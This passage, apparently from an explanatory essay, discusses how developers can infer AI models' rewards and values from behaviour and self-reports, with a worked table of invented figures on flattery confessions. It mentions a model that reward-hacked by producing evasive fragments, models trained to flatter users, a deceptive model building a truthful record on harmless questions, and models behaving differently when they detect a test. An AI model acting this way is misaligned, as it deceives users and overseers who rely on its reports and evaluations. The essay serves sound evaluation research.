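The distribution was updated over five rounds of data. When the estimate from any of the last four rounds was used to train a fresh model, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the real classifier. The estimate from the first round was less reliable, and a model trained on it learned to score well by producing evasive fragments. On a separate task about helpfulness, the inferred reward identified the trained model's output about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

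The ground truth here is the reward the developers used, which isn't necessarily what the trained model pursues in other settings. Bou and colleagues treat the distribution's narrowing over the rounds as a sign that ambiguity is shrinking, but it can narrow around a wrong answer if the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features. Five rounds gave a far narrower distribution than a single round, with similar accuracy. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result whether the same data arrive in one batch or five, so some of the narrowing may come from their approximation.

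### Making a self-report worth more

A developer can measure the likelihoods that the manager had to guess by training models to have particular tendencies. Suppose the developer trains some models to flatter users and others not to, then asks each model whether it flatters users. The percentages below are invented.

| Training on self-reports | Flatterers who admit it | Others who say they flatter | Effect of "yes" on the odds of flattery | Effect of "no" |
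|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 5% | Multiplied by 12 | Divided by 2.4 |
| Trained to deny it | 5% | 5% | None | None |
| Trained to confess | 90% | 45% | Multiplied by 2 | Divided by 5.5 |

Training models to confess can make their admissions weaker evidence, even as it strengthens the evidence from their denials. Anyone who uses such training therefore needs to know how often innocent models confess.

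How much a model's reports reveal also depends on which reports its training rewards. Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual errors, so they had not directly rewarded admissions about objectives. A developer who trains a model on the approved answer to "What do you value?" can no longer learn much from asking that question. Developers would do better to leave some questions about values out of training and keep them for testing.

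A model's behaviour best supports its statements about its values when the two agree across settings that require the model to give up different things. For example, a model that says it values honesty should correct a user who is wrong, report its own failed work, and answer questions even when the answers are unwelcome. Agreement between different models' statements is weaker evidence. If 20 models from different developers all say they value honesty, they may have learned the phrase from similar text.

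The manager can also test a model's self-knowledge by having it predict what it will do in 20 cases and then observing what it does. Suppose a model with good self-knowledge gets 90% of such predictions right and one without it gets 60%. Getting 18 of the 20 right would multiply the odds of good self-knowledge by about 92. This wouldn't show that the model is candid when it has something to lose, since Sobel's patient enemy would also build up an accurate record on harmless questions. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test.

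### Whether there is one reward function to find

All these methods assume that a model's behaviour reflects a reward function stable enough to be worth inferring. The main evidence for this is that models' choices are often consistent. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were less likely to make circular choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. In the experiment with questions, the correlation between a model's capability and how often it did this was −0.67.

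Some of the preferences also had no obvious origin in training. The models most liked questions that prompted the kind of writing they produce when free to write anything, usually reflections on subjects such as memory and attention. But an AI system had written these questions, and the models preferred well-written questions in general. Wang and colleagues also had no access to the versions of the models from before developers trained them to be assistants, so they could not trace where any preference began.

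Fitted preferences can also predict behaviour in a new setting. Abels and colleagues fitted a model's priorities and decision habits in one game and used them to predict its choices in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as ones that assumed the model pursued its instructed priorities perfectly.

However, consistent choices are weaker evidence than they seem. Some models strongly favoured the first option, and others the second, whatever the options were. When these models were excluded, the link between capability and consistency was weaker for questions and no longer clear for occupational tasks. The rankings in Zhou and Ackerman's study were highly consistent but had no detectable effect on the models' work. A ranking can therefore describe how a model answers one kind of question without guiding what it does elsewhere.

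The prompt also has a large influence on the values inferred. Abels and colleagues told models to adopt 23 different sets of priorities, and the priorities they inferred from each game correlated with the instructions at 0.87 to 0.92. Even so, models told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.98 in one game and 0.42 in another. Yamin and colleagues found that stating the probability of illness in the prompt changed the costs that best explained a model's decisions, although new information about a patient should change only the model's beliefs.

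Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

It therefore seems safer to infer a model's reward function for a given role and prompt, and to measure how stable it is across roles. Suppose tests make the manager 90% sure that a model puts honesty first when it chats with patients. The clinic now wants it to manage the waiting list as well. If a model's priorities carry over to such work 60% of the time, and otherwise there is a 50% chance that it puts honesty first, the manager should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%, sure that it will put honesty first in the new job. More conversations with patients could raise this to 80% at most, and to be surer than that, the manager would have to watch the model handle a waiting list.
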